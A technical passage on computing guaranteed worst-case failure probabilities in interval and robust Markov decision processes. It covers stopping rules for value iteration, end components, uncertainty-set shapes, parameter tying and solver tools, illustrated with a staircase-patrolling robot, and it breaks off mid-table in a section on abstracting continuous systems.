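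Slow driving has the better worst case under both sets of intervals, but the Clopper–Pearson intervals support it more strongly. Under them, slow driving reaches the edge at most 10.0% of the time and fast driving at least 13.7%, so slow is safer in every model in the set. Hoeffding's intervals overlap, with slow as high as 15.9% and fast as low as 9.1%, so fast is safer in some models in that set.

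### Why value iteration can stop too early

Without a finite horizon, value iteration approaches its limit but never reaches it, so software needs a stopping rule. The common rule is to stop when the values barely change from one iteration to the next. But a small change does not mean that the values are close to the limit, because many small changes can add up to a large one.

*Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs* (Haddad and Monmege, 2016) gives an example with 21 states in a row. From the middle state, the system moves left or right with equal probability. From any other state, it moves one step further out or returns to the middle, again with equal probability, until it reaches either end and stops. By symmetry, it stops at the left end with probability 0.5. With a threshold of 0.001, the verification tool PRISM reported convergence after ten iterations and returned 0.000977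 for this probability. With a stopping rule based on relative changes instead, it reported convergence after 780 iterations and returned 0.198.

Iteration from zero approaches the failure probability from below, so stopping early makes the system look safer than it is. The patrolling robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of falling on each round and is certain to fall eventually. With a threshold of one in a million, the absolute stopping rule stops at once and returns a failure probability of 0.0000001%. The relative rule stops after about a million iterations and returns 0.1%.

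One could instead calculate in advance how many rounds are enough. Haddad and Monmege derive this number from the smallest transition probability and the number of steps needed to reach an end. For the row of 21 states, it is 70,710. In *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) consider bounds of this kind far too pessimistic for most models. Linear programming avoids the stopping problem, but they report that it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states.

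### Iterating from both sides

The better solution is to run a second iteration from above. It uses the same update but starts with 1 in every state not known to be safe. The true value always lies between the two results, and the computation stops when they are close enough. A team around Brázdil and, later, Haddad and Monmege discovered this method independently about a decade ago. For the row of 21 states, the computation stopped after 10,548 rounds with bounds of 0.4995 and 0.5005.

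For the robot with Clopper–Pearson intervals, it takes only a few rounds.

| Rounds | Corridor, from below | Corridor, from above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.000% | 10.000% |
| 4 | 1.090% | 1.900% |
| 6 | 1.098% | 1.171% |
| 8 | 1.099% | 1.105% |

A user who only wants to know whether the risk is below r doesn't have to wait for the lower and upper values to meet. The upper value is a valid bound after every round, and the policy that chooses the minimising actions for the current upper values has a worst-case failure probability no higher than those values. With a risk limit of 2%, the engineers could stop after three rounds.

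A single update can also check a set of proposed upper bounds. If none of them rises, they are all valid. Suppose the proposed bounds are 1.11% for the corridor and 11.1% for the edge. The update gives 0.100 × 11.1% = 1.11% for the corridor and 10% + 0.900 × 1.11% = 11.0% for the edge, so both bounds hold. Optimistic value iteration uses this check. It iterates from below until the values seem to have settled, adds a small margin, and tests the result.

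Users of a one-sided tool can get a safe upper bound on the failure probability by computing the lowest probability of reaching "done", with the policy maximising it and nature minimising it. Iteration from zero underestimates this probability, so one minus the result is never below the true failure probability. For the patrolling robot, which has no "done" state, this gives 100%, which happens to be correct.

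### Loops that the system never has to leave

Iteration from both sides can get stuck. Suppose the robot can also wait in the corridor, which always leaves it where it is. By waiting forever, it can avoid falling, so the lowest possible failure probability is 0. The iteration from below stays at 0, but the iteration from above stops decreasing at 1.1%. At that point waiting also has a value of 1.1%, because it leads back to the corridor, so both 0 and 1.1% solve the equation.

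The waiting robot is an example of an end component, a group of states and some of their actions within which the system can remain forever and get from any state to any other. According to Brázdil and colleagues, end components are the only cause of the upper values failing to converge in an ordinary MDP. An algorithm can find them from the list of possible transitions, without using the probabilities.

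Haddad and Monmege treat end components differently depending on whether the policy minimises or maximises the failure probability. For the minimum, they merge every end component that contains no failure state into one safe state with a value of 0. This would be wrong for the maximum, because a policy could leave the end component and then fail. They instead shrink each end component to a single state, delete the actions that stay inside it, and keep the ones that lead out. After either change, the equation has only one solution, and the lower and upper bounds converge to it.

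(A minimum of 0 is mathematically correct but not much use to an owner who wants the job done. If waiting forever is unacceptable, the analyst has to add a requirement to finish or remove the action.)

Haddad and Monmege also extend the method to intervals, but in their version the policy chooses the transition probabilities as well as the actions, so there is no opponent. Their maximum is therefore the highest failure probability over all policies and all models in the set. For the robot, this is 3.7%, reached by driving fast. This maximum is useful if nobody knows how the robot will behave, but it doesn't identify the safest policy.

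### A two-sided algorithm for robust MDPs

Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft consider the case where the policy and nature work against each other. Their algorithm first shrinks the end components, then sets an upper and a lower value for each state and updates both with the robust Bellman equation until they differ by less than the chosen precision. The algorithm also handles total rewards, and it handles failure probabilities by using the reward on arrival from Wu and Koutsoukos.

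Earlier programs with guarantees turned the robust MDP into an explicit game, in which every corner of every uncertainty set is a separate move for nature. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid building this game by solving the inner maximum directly at each update, using the sorting rule for intervals and other methods for other shapes. This saves memory and also allows sets with curved boundaries, which have infinitely many corners.

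The guarantee requires that the uncertainty sets be rectangular and closed, and that all distributions in the same set have the same support. Under this constant-support assumption, nature can change a transition's probability but cannot remove the transition or add a new one. This makes it safe to shrink end components, because nature cannot change which loops exist.

The largest speed-ups in the experiments come from a comparison with programs that build the explicit game, and that comparison measured the time to compute long-run average reward rather than the probability of failure. On a grid world of 15 by 15 cells, the new algorithm took less than a second and the best competing program took 136 seconds. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the new algorithm took 6 seconds, while the competitors timed out after 15 minutes. Part of the difference may come from the programming language, since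 the competitors are written in Python and the new prototype in Java.

The comparison with PRISM, which doesn't build the game either, is more relevant to failure probabilities. Here the times are in seconds, and the prototype computed both bounds to a precision of one in a million.

| Model | States | New algorithm | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| firewire | 46,878 | 78 | 111 |
| frozenlake | 22,500 | 52 | 25 |
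| lake_swarm | 20,736 | 60 | 68 |
| brp | 217,155 | 88 | 40 |

PRISM was about twice as fast on two of the models and slower on the other two. The results agreed on all four, so PRISM's stopping rule caused no errors in these cases. Getting a guarantee therefore takes at most about twice as long here, which seems worthwhile for an answer that somebody will use as a safety claim.

### Intervals that contain zero

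If a transition's interval starts at zero, nature can remove the transition, which can raise the worst-case failure probability more than a slightly worse transition probability would. Suppose the recover action could also leave the robot at the edge for another try. The engineers know that each try ends in a fall at most 0.1% of the time, but they have so little data that the interval for returning to the corridor starts at zero and the one for staying at the edge reaches up to one. Nature sets the probability of returning to zero, so the robot keeps trying until it falls, and the worst-case failure probability from the edge is 100%. If the robot returned to the corridor in at least half of its tries, the figure would be about 0.2%.

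In other models, the worst case is harmless but the computation fails. Suppose there is a door in front of the corridor, and the probabilities of "still blocked" and "through" each have an interval from 0 to 1. Nature gains nothing from blocking the robot forever, since a blocked robot never falls, so the worst case is the corridor's 1.1%. But the iteration from above starts at 100%, and nature can always keep all the probability on "still blocked", where the value is still 100%, so the upper bound never decreases. Here nature controls the loop, so the algorithm cannot simply declare it safe.

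Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition either has a lower bound above zero or is impossible, and unstable otherwise. In a stable model, nature cannot change which transitions exist, so the states with a failure probability of exactly 0 or 1 are the same as in an ordinary MDP, and fast graph algorithms can find them. In an unstable model, these states can depend on nature's choices, so the analyst has to solve a game to find them.

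The distinction between stable and unstable interval MDPs matters even more for requirements that go beyond avoiding failure, such as "return to the charger again and again". Software usually handles these by combining the model with an automaton that tracks the requirement. The automata that work for ordinary MDPs also work for stable interval MDPs, but unstable ones need a more restricted type. In an ordinary MDP, a familiar shortcut is to compute the best probability of reaching states from which success is certain, because this equals the best probability of meeting the requirement. The two can differ in an unstable interval MDP. Bahmani and colleagues give an example in which the best probability of meeting the requirement is 2/3, but the best probability of reaching those states is only 1/3.

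They write that models learned from data are naturally stable, because every observed transition has a positive probability. Its observed frequency is positive, but its interval can still include zero. Hoeffding's interval for ten falls in 200 tries runs from 0 to 0.159, so the robot's model is unstable with Hoeffding's intervals, though it is stable with Clopper–Pearson's. Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound above zero, about 0.00004, even for a single occurrence in 200 tries. Both formulas give a lower bound of zero for a transition that never occurred. The robot's instability is harmless because, for any probabilities within the intervals, slow driving finishes the job at least 84% of the time and fast driving at least 69%, so no loop can last forever.

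For uncertainty sets with finitely many corners, which include intervals, Meggendorfer and colleagues also have a two-sided algorithm without the constant-support assumption, but only for maximising rewards and for certain shortest-path problems. Safety analysis needs minimising, for which a guaranteed stopping rule may require them to go through exponentially many combinations of possible transitions. They suspect that a better method exists but leave the question open. A guess can still be tested: for the blocked door, 1.2% passes if the corridor has a bound of 1.11%. However, no efficient procedure is known that is sure to find such a guess.

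Bahmani and colleagues bring the lower and upper values together differently, by multiplying the upper value by a number slightly below one in every round. They return the lower value when the two cross. This is safe for their purpose, which is to maximise the probability of success, because the lower value does not overstate it. For a failure probability, the user needs the upper value, and shrinking it could understate the risk. Their second algorithm starts with an arbitrary choice for nature, finds the best policy against it, improves nature's choice, and repeats. It gives exact values when it finishes, but until then it overestimates success because nature's choice is not yet the worst one. On a model with 1,600 states, it settled after about five rounds.

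The easiest fix may be to replace a lower bound of zero with a tiny positive one, as Schnitzer and colleagues do. That makes the model stable, provided the transition exists and is at least that likely. It can also make the iteration very slow. If the robot gets through the blocked door with probability at least one in a million, the upper bound needs about 6.9 million rounds to come within 0.1 percentage points of the right answer.

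### How long horizons make a bound empty

An exact computation can still return a useless number. Suppose a patrolling robot has taken 10,000 steps without a failure, and each step carries the same unknown risk p. At 99% confidence, the highest p compatible with this record solves

(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.01

which gives 0.046% per step. Over the next 1,000 steps, the bound on the failure probability is 1 − (1 − p)^1,000, or 37%. Over 10,000 steps it is 99%, and as the horizon grows it tends to 100%. Nobody has seen the robot fail, and the model allows for near-certain failure.

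More data can lower the bound, but the amount needed grows in proportion to the horizon. To bring the bound for 1,000 steps down to 1%, the engineers would need about 458,000 steps without a failure. At this confidence level, they need about 458 steps of testing for every step they want to cover, so no finite amount of testing is enough for an unlimited horizon.

One solution is to compute the worst-case probability of failure over a limited period, such as one shift or the time between two inspections. The user then has to read the result as a risk per period, which adds up if the robot works for many periods.

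Safe states that the system never leaves also keep the bound low. The staircase robot has no horizon, but its bound is only 1.1% because every job ends in either "done" or a fall. If the robot starts a new job after each one it completes, "done" is no longer final. With the same worst-case probabilities, the bound for 100 jobs is then 67%. Even with the estimated frequencies, the failure probability over 100 jobs would be 23%.

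The strongest remedy is to know that a failure cannot happen. If the owner installs a gate across the stairs that the robot cannot open, the transition to "fall" has a probability of exactly zero, and a robot that stays behind the gate has a failure probability of zero over any horizon. The engineers would have to justify this claim by citing the gate rather than a record of runs without a fall.

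### When a failure probability can be learned at all

The patrolling robot illustrates a general limit. Learning theorists call a method probably approximately correct (PAC) if, after a finite number of samples, its policy is very likely to be close to the best one. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022) and Alur and colleagues (2022) proved negative results about such guarantees. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* that, as a consequence, no PAC method exists for reaching a state over an unlimited horizon if the transition probabilities are completely unknown. PAC methods do exist when p_min is known.

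Palasamudram and colleagues give an algorithm that does not require knowing p_min. In stage k, it sets its guess for p_min, the permitted error in the result and the permitted probability of a mistake all to 1/2^k. It then simulates the system, shrinks the end components, iterates from both sides and outputs a policy. At some stage, the guess for p_min becomes low enough to be correct. Later, the permitted error becomes smaller than the gap between the best policy and the second best, so any policy within the permitted error must be optimal. The permitted probabilities of a mistake have a finite sum, so with probability one only finitely many stages go wrong, and the algorithm outputs only optimal policies from some stage onward.

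For a robot with the observed frequencies, that stage would be the seventh, because fast and slow driving differ by about 0.97 percentage points and 1/2^7 is 0.78%. But someone who doesn't know the probabilities can't work this out. Palasamudram and colleagues prove a general lower limit for the gap. For a model of this size whose probabilities are multiples of 1/20, that limit is around 10^−41, which corresponds to stage 136.

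The guarantee is therefore of limited use for a safety claim. The user will eventually have the right policy but can't tell when, and the algorithm never certifies how often that policy fails. Finding a good policy can take much less data than proving that it is good. In tests on nine standard models, the policy's quality usually stopped changing at stage 2. In a model of the dining philosophers, a classic problem about processes that share resources, the upper and lower bounds only began to converge around stage 16.

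### Software

An analyst with an interval model has a choice of programs, which differ mainly in how they stop.

| Program | Questions about interval models | Rule for stopping without a horizon |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | reachability with or without a horizon, total reward | values barely change |
| IntervalMDP.jl | reachability with or without a horizon, discounted reward | values barely change |
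| Meggendorfer and colleagues' prototype | total and long-run reward, also for sets of other shapes | upper and lower bounds meet |

PRISM is the most established of these and has its own language for describing models. Brázdil and colleagues report that developers have since built the two-sided stopping rule into model checkers for ordinary MDPs. But Meggendorfer and colleagues found in 2024 that PRISM still stopped without a guarantee on interval models. PRISM also requires constant support.

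Mathiesen, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2024) present *IntervalMDP.jl*, a Julia package that can run on graphics processors. They apply the sorting rule, which appears sequential, in parallel by adding up in advance how much probability the earlier states in the order can take. They timed the package against PRISM and the older bmdp-tool on 35 models, with a horizon of 200 steps. On the largest model, bmdp-tool took 6,865 seconds, PRISM 1,235, and IntervalMDP.jl 372 on an ordinary processor and 30 on a graphics card. The graphics card is faster only above roughly 25,000 transitions, because of its startup time.

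The horizon was fixed, so every program ran exactly 200 rounds and none needed a rule for when to stop. On fixed-horizon problems, PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl are as sound as the two-sided algorithm apart from rounding errors, which IntervalMDP.jl can avoid by using exact fractions. For problems without a horizon, Mathiesen and colleagues have the program stop when the change in the last round is within a tolerance set by the user, which has the same weakness as PRISM's rule.

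Speed also depends on how a program stores the model. When Meggendorfer and colleagues tried IntervalMDP.jl on the four models they had used for PRISM, it ran out of memory while loading each one. They suspect this happened because it lists every transition explicitly, while PRISM works from a compact description. They draw no conclusion about IntervalMDP.jl's speed.

Neither comparison tests Storm, another widely used model checker, as a solver for interval models. Mathiesen and colleagues believed that PRISM and bmdp-tool were the only tools for the task, and Meggendorfer and colleagues used Storm in their experiments only as a library inside the slower Python programs. Storm's default method for ordinary MDPs is a form of value iteration, so anyone who plans to use it for a safety claim should find out which stopping rule it applies to intervals. The row of 21 states is a good test, with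 each probability of one half entered as an interval from 0.5 to 0.5. A program that returns a value far from one half on this test should not yet be used to certify a robot.

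## Tightening a bound that is too loose

A worst-case failure probability can be high because the system is dangerous or because the data are scarce. To find out which, the analyst can compare it with the best-case probability for the same intervals, computed by applying the sorting rule in the opposite order.

For the robot that always drives slowly, the risk is 0.04% in the best case, 1.1% in the worst case, and 0.26% under the observed frequencies. The engineers' next step depends on where the risk limit lies among these numbers. If the limit is 1%, the data allow both a safe and an unsafe robot, and more information could settle the matter. If the limit is 0.03%, the robot is too dangerous even in the most favourable model, so the engineers should change it. If the limit is 0.2%, the data don't rule out an acceptable robot, but the estimate is above the limit, so further tests will probably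 confirm the problem.

### Which transitions to work on

Narrowing the widest interval doesn't always tighten the bound. In the robot's model, the widest interval is for fast driving, which the safest policy never uses. The table shows how the bound would change if the engineers tried one action 200 more times and saw the same frequencies again.

| 200 extra tries of | Bound from corridor | Bound from edge |
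|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1.10% | 11.0% |
| fast | 1.10% | 11.0% |
| slow | 0.89% | 10.8% |
| recover | 0.91% | 9.1% |

Slow and recover are about equally worth testing for a robot that starts in the corridor, but recover is far more worth testing for one that starts at the edge.

Recomputing the bound for every possible test takes too long in a large model. *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains* (Badings, Junges and colleagues, 2023) instead computes the derivative of the worst-case value with respect to each sample size. Its example is a vehicle crossing an area with five types of terrain, each with its own probability of slipping. The expected travel time is most sensitive to the slipping probability on terrain 4, with a derivative of 23, compared with 16 for terrain 1. But there are already 60 samples from terrain 4 and only 12 from terrain 1, so one more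 sample from terrain 1 should lower the upper bound on travel time by about 2.7 steps, while one more from terrain 4 should lower it by only 0.07. Terrain 3 has a derivative of zero because the route never crosses it.

The method first solves the robust problem for a fixed policy as a linear program and identifies which limits on the transition probabilities are binding. Each derivative then requires solving only one system of linear equations. On a model with 20,000 states and 1,000 unknown probabilities, solving the robust problem took 340 seconds, computing all the derivatives took 160 seconds, and finding only the largest took 3.5 seconds. A derivative may not exist where several choices of transition probabilities are equally bad. The derivatives apply only to the fixed policy, so the analyst should recompute everything if new data make another policy better.

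### Intervals, L1 balls and ellipsoids

An L1 ball puts one limit on the whole distribution of next states. The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For an action with m possible next states and n tries, Weissman's inequality of 2003 gives the radius

ε = √( 2 ln((2^m − 2)/δ_a) / n )

where δ_a is the action's share of δ. With probability at least 1 − δ_a, the true distribution lies within ε of the observed frequencies.

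The inner step is again simple. Nature adds up to ε/2 to the probability of the next state with the highest failure probability and removes the same amount from the others, starting with the safest. The limit is ε/2 because moved probability counts twice, once where it leaves and once where it arrives. With two next states, this gives exactly Hoeffding's interval, as Meggendorfer and colleagues point out.

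With more next states, the result depends on the frequencies. The table compares the shapes on two examples with 200 tries per action and a share of 0.0167 for each action. The first is "always slow" in the cautious version of the robot's model, where every action may lead to any of the four states. The second is a single action with ten possible next states, each of which occurred 20 times. Five lead to certain failure and five are safe.

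| Uncertainty set | Robot, always slow | Ten equally frequent outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies only | 0.26% | 50% |
| Hoeffding intervals | 13.9% | 100% |
| L1 ball | 14.5% | 67% |
| Clopper–Pearson intervals | 4.2% | 77% |

The L1 ball gives a loose bound in the robot example because its radius does not depend on the observed frequencies. Nature can move 13 percentage points of probability from "done" to "fall", although the data contain no direct falls. The Clopper–Pearson interval limits the probability of a direct fall to 3.0%. In the example with ten outcomes, intervals let nature raise the probabilities of all five bad outcomes at once, while the L1 ball limits the total increase. An analyst can also intersect the two sets, which requires dividing δ between them and solving a small linear program at each step.

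The radius of the L1 ball grows roughly with the square root of the number of next states. Meggendorfer and colleagues cite earlier work that found this scaling poor and split each action into a chain of two-way choices. For a two-way choice, however, the L1 ball is the same as Hoeffding's interval, and the Clopper–Pearson interval is better. Clopper–Pearson is therefore normally the right starting point for rare failures.

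Separate sets for each action still allow every estimate to be wrong in the worst direction at once, which is unlikely when the errors are independent. A likelihood region excludes such combinations by keeping only the models under which the observed counts are not too improbable. For large samples, it is close to an ellipsoid around the estimate. Li, Kuhn and Sutter (2023) note in *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* that such ellipsoids are the smallest possible confidence sets as the sample size tends to infinity.

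For the slow robot, the normal approximation gives a bound of 0.82% with separate intervals and 0.70% with one ellipsoid at the same confidence level. Neither figure has a finite-sample guarantee, so the comparison shows only the effect of changing the set's shape. The ellipsoid also links the errors for slow and recover, so they can no longer vary independently, which makes the worst case much harder to compute.

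### Rectangular and coupled sets

Uncertainty sets differ in which transition probabilities can depend on the same unknown. A set is (s,a)-rectangular if nature chooses the probabilities separately for each state and action. This is what "rectangular" has meant so far, and the robot's three intervals form such a set. A set is s-rectangular if actions in the same state may share an unknown but different states may not. For example, one slippery patch may affect both fast and slow driving from the corridor. If the same patch also affects recovery at the edge, two states share an unknown and the set is coupled.

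Dynamic programming works for (s,a)-rectangular sets because the worst-case transition probabilities for each state and action can be combined into one model that is still in the set. In a coupled set, the combined model may fall outside the set. For example, the worst case might be a slippery floor for one state and a dry floor for another, while every model in the set has the same floor in both.

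It also works for s-rectangular sets, but then the order of moves matters. Suilen and colleagues illustrate this with rewards, but the following example uses failures. A robot must take one of two doors. The left one leads to failure with probability x and the right one with probability 1 − x, where x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sets x after the robot chooses a door, the worst-case failure probability is 90%. If nature sets x first, the robot can toss a coin and reduce this to 50%. The analyst must therefore decide whether x can depend on the action. If it cannot, the best policy may need to be random.

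In *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) prove that for discounted rewards, these two rectangular types are the only ones that always allow dynamic programming. Some coupled sets also allow it if the reward doesn't depend on the next state, such as sets in which every action's distribution is a fixed mixture of a few unknown distributions. But the worst case for such a set equals the worst case for the smallest rectangular set containing it, so the coupling doesn't lower the bound.

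With coupled sets, even evaluating a fixed policy is hard in general. Li and colleagues restate a theorem by Wiesemann and colleagues that deciding whether the policy's worst-case cost exceeds a given value is strongly NP-hard, even if linear inequalities describe the set. Unless P = NP, no algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in the size of the model.

### What ignoring a tie costs

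The usual approach is to ignore dependencies between the transition probabilities in different states and let them vary separately. This is sound because the larger set contains every model in the original one, so the maximum failure probability can't fall. But the bound can be pessimistic. Suppose a robot crosses a ramp and then a tiled floor, and its tyres grip well on one surface only if they grip badly on the other. The risk of failure is x on the ramp and 10% − x on the tiles, with x between 0 and 10%. Whatever x is, the robot fails in at most 10% of its runs. If the two risks can vary separately, both can be 10%, and the bound becomes 19%.

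Letting an unknown vary between states doesn't loosen the bound if all the risks rise with that unknown. If a slippery floor makes every action more dangerous, the worst case is the most slippery floor everywhere, whether or not the floor has to be the same in every state. So before trying to enforce consistency, the analyst should check whether the worst case without that constraint would violate it.

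Li and colleagues give several algorithms for coupled sets. One uses random search to find the worst case of a fixed policy, which is slow but reaches the global maximum. Another is faster but approximate, and its error grows with a measure of how far the set is from rectangular. A search that tries out models cannot find a case worse than the true worst case, so if it stops early, it understates the risk. Dropping the coupling overstates the risk, so using both methods gives a lower and an upper limit on the coupled worst case. If the limits are close, there is no need to solve the coupled problem exactly.

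### Whether nature can change its choice

The tyre example assumed that x stays the same for the whole run. If the grip can change between the ramp and the tiles, 19% is the right answer. With coupled sets, the analyst therefore has to know whether the unknown is constant, as with worn tyres, or can change during the run, as with a puddle that may dry.

A policy can also learn about an unknown that stays constant. Suppose the floor is either dry or waxed for the whole run. A robot that drifts early has reason to suspect wax and slow down. If nature can switch floors at every step, earlier drifts don't help predict the next one. Suilen and colleagues note that for a finite list of candidate models, the best policy may depend on the whole history and include random choices.

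For (s,a)-rectangular sets such as intervals, letting the transition probabilities change between steps affects the bound only over a fixed horizon, because the worst-case probabilities may then differ between early steps and those near the end. The standard computation allows the probabilities to change.

### Using shared causes to narrow the intervals

Ties between transition probabilities can also help before the worst-case computation, because data about one action then help estimate the probabilities for others. Suppose the engineers can show that the robot's risks all depend on θ, the probability that a wheel slips. Slow driving leads to the edge with probability θ, the recover action ends in a fall with probability θ, and fast driving leads to the edge with probability 4θ.

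Slow and recover now have the same expression, so the engineers can pool their counts into 20 events in 400 tries. This is called parameter tying. They also split δ between only two expressions now. The Clopper–Pearson interval for θ is then 2.9% to 8.0%, and the worst-case failure probability of "always slow" falls from 1.1% to 0.70%.

The engineers can't pool the counts for fast driving with the others, because 4θ is a different expression, but these counts still limit θ. With 40 events in 200 tries, 4θ lies between 14.0% and 27.2%, so θ lies between 3.5% and 6.8%. Ruling out values above 6.8% lowers the bound to 0.49% for a robot that never drives fast. To get below 0.5% with separate intervals, the engineers would need about 1,060 tries each of slow and recover instead of 200.

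In *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker turn this into a general method. The analyst supplies a parametric model, in which each transition probability is an expression in a few unknown parameters. The method pools the counts from transitions with the same expression and computes an interval for each expression. It then keeps only the parameter values that put every expression inside its interval. The resulting region contains the true parameter values with probability at least 1 − δ.

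If the expressions are linear, the region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Products such as θ₁ × θ₂ give it curved sides, so the method bounds each product with linear inequalities. These can only enlarge the region, so the guarantee still holds.

The region generally gives a coupled set, so the last step relaxes it to a rectangular one. There are three ways to do this:

- **By action.** Nature can pick a different point in the region for each state and action. This is the tightest option, but value iteration has to solve a linear program for every state and action in every round, unless the region has few enough corners to list.
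- **By expression.** Two linear programs find the lowest and highest value of each expression over the region. They run once, and the result is an ordinary interval MDP.
- **By parameter.** Two linear programs find the range of each parameter, and the method computes the intervals from those ranges. This is cheap if there are few parameters, but it loses the ties between them. If the data fix the average of two parameters at 0.5 but allow each to be anything from 0 to 1, this option allows the average to be anything from 0 to 1 as well.

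### Results on larger models

For their main comparison, the team sampled 100,000 runs of each system, choosing actions uniformly at random, and built every set at 99.9% confidence. They computed the worst and best values of the policy that is optimal in the true model. The baseline already pools identical expressions, so any improvement is in addition to the gain from parameter tying. In Aircraft, the value is the probability of crossing a grid without a collision. In Mars Rover, it is the probability of reaching a target while keeping in radio contact, and in Parallel Betting, it is the expected winnings.

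| Model | Pooled intervals | By parameter | By expression | By action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (200, 40) | 0.628–0.920, 688 s | 0.550–0.928, 878 s | 0.754–0.850, 883 s | 0.769–0.838, 4,464 s |
| Mars Rover (50, 50) | 0–0.797, 92 s | 0.177–0.833, 137 s | 0.488–0.515, 115 s | over 2 hours |
| Parallel Betting (20) | 13–110, 21 s | 25.4–31.7, 666 s | over 2 hours | over 2 hours |

On the Aircraft model, which has 294,458 states, relaxing by expression reduces the gap between the best and worst case from 0.36 to 0.12 of the true value. The worst-case probability of not getting across falls from 37.2% to 24.6%. Relaxing by action lowers it slightly further, to 23.1%, but takes five times as long. For the rover, pooled intervals can't rule out that the mission always fails, while relaxing by expression guarantees success at least 48.8% of the time and takes 23 seconds longer.

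Relaxing by expression seems the best default, but it can take too long when a model has many distinct expressions. Parallel Betting has 185,209 of them and only three parameters, and only relaxing by parameter finished in time. On a model of customer engagement, though, relaxing by parameter widened the range of expected costs from 38.4–49.3 to 16.6–5,422. Intersecting the new intervals with the pooled ones would prevent this.

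(One row of the results contradicts the theory. For the middle-sized model of an underwater glider, the range from pooled intervals starts at 62.3, but the tighter sets give 58.8 to about 59.1. A smaller set can't produce values outside the range of a larger one, so these figures can't all come from the same data.)

The team also tried an ellipsoid in parameter space. Relaxing it by action timed out on every model because each step requires a second-order cone program, which is harder to solve than a linear program. Relaxing it by expression finished on 16 of the 18 models. They conclude that regions built from intervals are consistently tighter, but in their table the ellipsoid gives 0.768–0.844 on the largest Aircraft model, which is narrower than the 0.754–0.850 from intervals. Building the ellipsoid's intervals for that model took 1,667 seconds instead of 61.

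### When no parameter value fits

Sometimes no parameter value satisfies all the intervals, so the feasible region is empty. Suppose half of the 200 fast runs had led to the edge. The interval for 4θ would then require θ above 10%, while the pooled counts for slow and recover require it to be at most 8.0%. If the parametric model were correct, an empty region would occur with probability at most δ, so finding one is evidence against the assumed structure at significance level δ. Treating the intervals separately would never reveal the conflict, because each is plausible by itself.

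Schnitzer, Abate and Parker recommend falling back on the original intervals when the region is empty. These intervals should be computed from unpooled counts, since pooling assumes the structure that the test gave reason to doubt.

The region can be non-empty even when the structure is wrong. Suppose the true probability of reaching the edge is 6% when driving slowly and 20% when driving fast, and recover fails 10% of the time. No single θ fits these probabilities. But if the counts match them exactly, values of θ between 5.2% and 6.8% satisfy both intervals, and the engineers get a bound of 0.49%, which is below the true failure probability of 0.63%. The confidence level doesn't account for this error, because it assumes that the expressions are correct. Engineers need a reason for the structure that doesn't depend on the counts, such as a shared component or a known physical law. They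 must also test the robot under the conditions in which it will work.

### Choosing between data, shape and structure

If the failure probability at the observed frequencies is above the risk limit, the system probably needs changing, and none of these methods is likely to help. If only the worst-case probability is above the limit, the analyst should find the transitions that most affect it and estimate how many more tries would bring it below the limit. If that many tries are feasible, collecting more data is the best choice because it adds no new assumptions. However, halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many tries, so the number needed grows quickly.

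Changing the shape of the uncertainty set takes only computing time, and is worth trying when an influential action has many possible outcomes with similar frequencies. Structural assumptions can save the most data if a few causes affect many transitions, but the bound then depends on whether the engineers have identified those causes correctly. The analyst should choose the shape and the structure before seeing the counts, or divide δ among the alternatives, because picking whichever gives the lowest bound afterwards weakens the guarantee.

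With a risk limit of 1%, 200 more slow runs would probably be enough for the robot. If the frequencies stayed the same, the bound would be just under 1% even after splitting δ between the two sets of intervals. With a limit of 0.5%, the engineers would have to either run well over a thousand more tests or defend a claim about wheels.

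## Building an interval model of a continuous system

The model of the staircase robot has only four states because its engineers treat every position near the top step as "edge". The robot's actual position is a distance in centimetres, and a drone has speeds as well as positions. Such systems have infinitely many states, so engineers cannot try an action 200 times in each one. Instead, they divide the states into finitely many cells and build an interval MDP whose intervals are wide enough to contain the transition probabilities from every point in a cell. They call this model an abstraction of the system.

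### From cells to a policy and back

The analyst first picks a bounded region and divides it into cells, often boxes on a regular grid. Each cell becomes one state. Everything outside the region becomes one extra state that the system never leaves, and this state counts as a failure because the model does not cover what happens there. A cell is also a failure state if it contains any unsafe point, and it is a goal state only if all its points are in the goal.

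An abstract action can be a fixed input, such as a certain motor voltage, or a target, such as "go to the middle of cell 7". With a target, the controller measures the exact position and computes the input that leads from there to the target, so two points in the same cell may get different inputs. A target action is available in a cell only if such an input exists for every point in the cell.

The analyst then bounds the transition probabilities. If p(x, j) is the probability of landing in cell j from the point x, the interval for moving from cell i to cell j runs

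from min over x in cell i of p(x, j)

to max over x in cell i of p(x, j)

with a margin at both ends for estimation error. Solving the model works as for any interval MDP. To use the resulting policy, the controller measures the state at every step, finds its cell, looks up the action and applies the matching input.

The bound also holds for the real system because the true distribution over cells always lies inside the intervals. Nature must be able to choose a new distribution at every step, because the robot may be 22 cm from the stairs on one visit to a cell and 38 cm on the next, which changes its transition probabilities. The sequence of cells isn't a Markov process, since the position within a cell depends on how the robot got there, but nature's choices include the true distribution for every such history.

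### One cell in numbers

Suppose the robot turns on the spot somewhere between 20 and 40 cm from the top step. Its wheels slip towards the stairs, and it falls if the slip is longer than its distance from the top step. Of the 200 slips the engineers have measured, 10 were longer than 20 cm, 5 were longer than 30 cm and 2 were longer than 40 cm.

The probability of a fall depends on where in the cell the robot is. The observed frequency is 5% at the near edge and 1% at the far edge, and both frequencies have sampling error. In *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) account for both position and sampling error by counting the noise samples twice. The first count includes only samples that would carry the robot into the destination from every point in the cell, here the 2 slips over 40 cm. The second includes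 all samples that would do so from at least one point, here the 10 slips over 20 cm. The interval runs from the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the first count to the upper bound for the second.

| What the interval for a fall allows for | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
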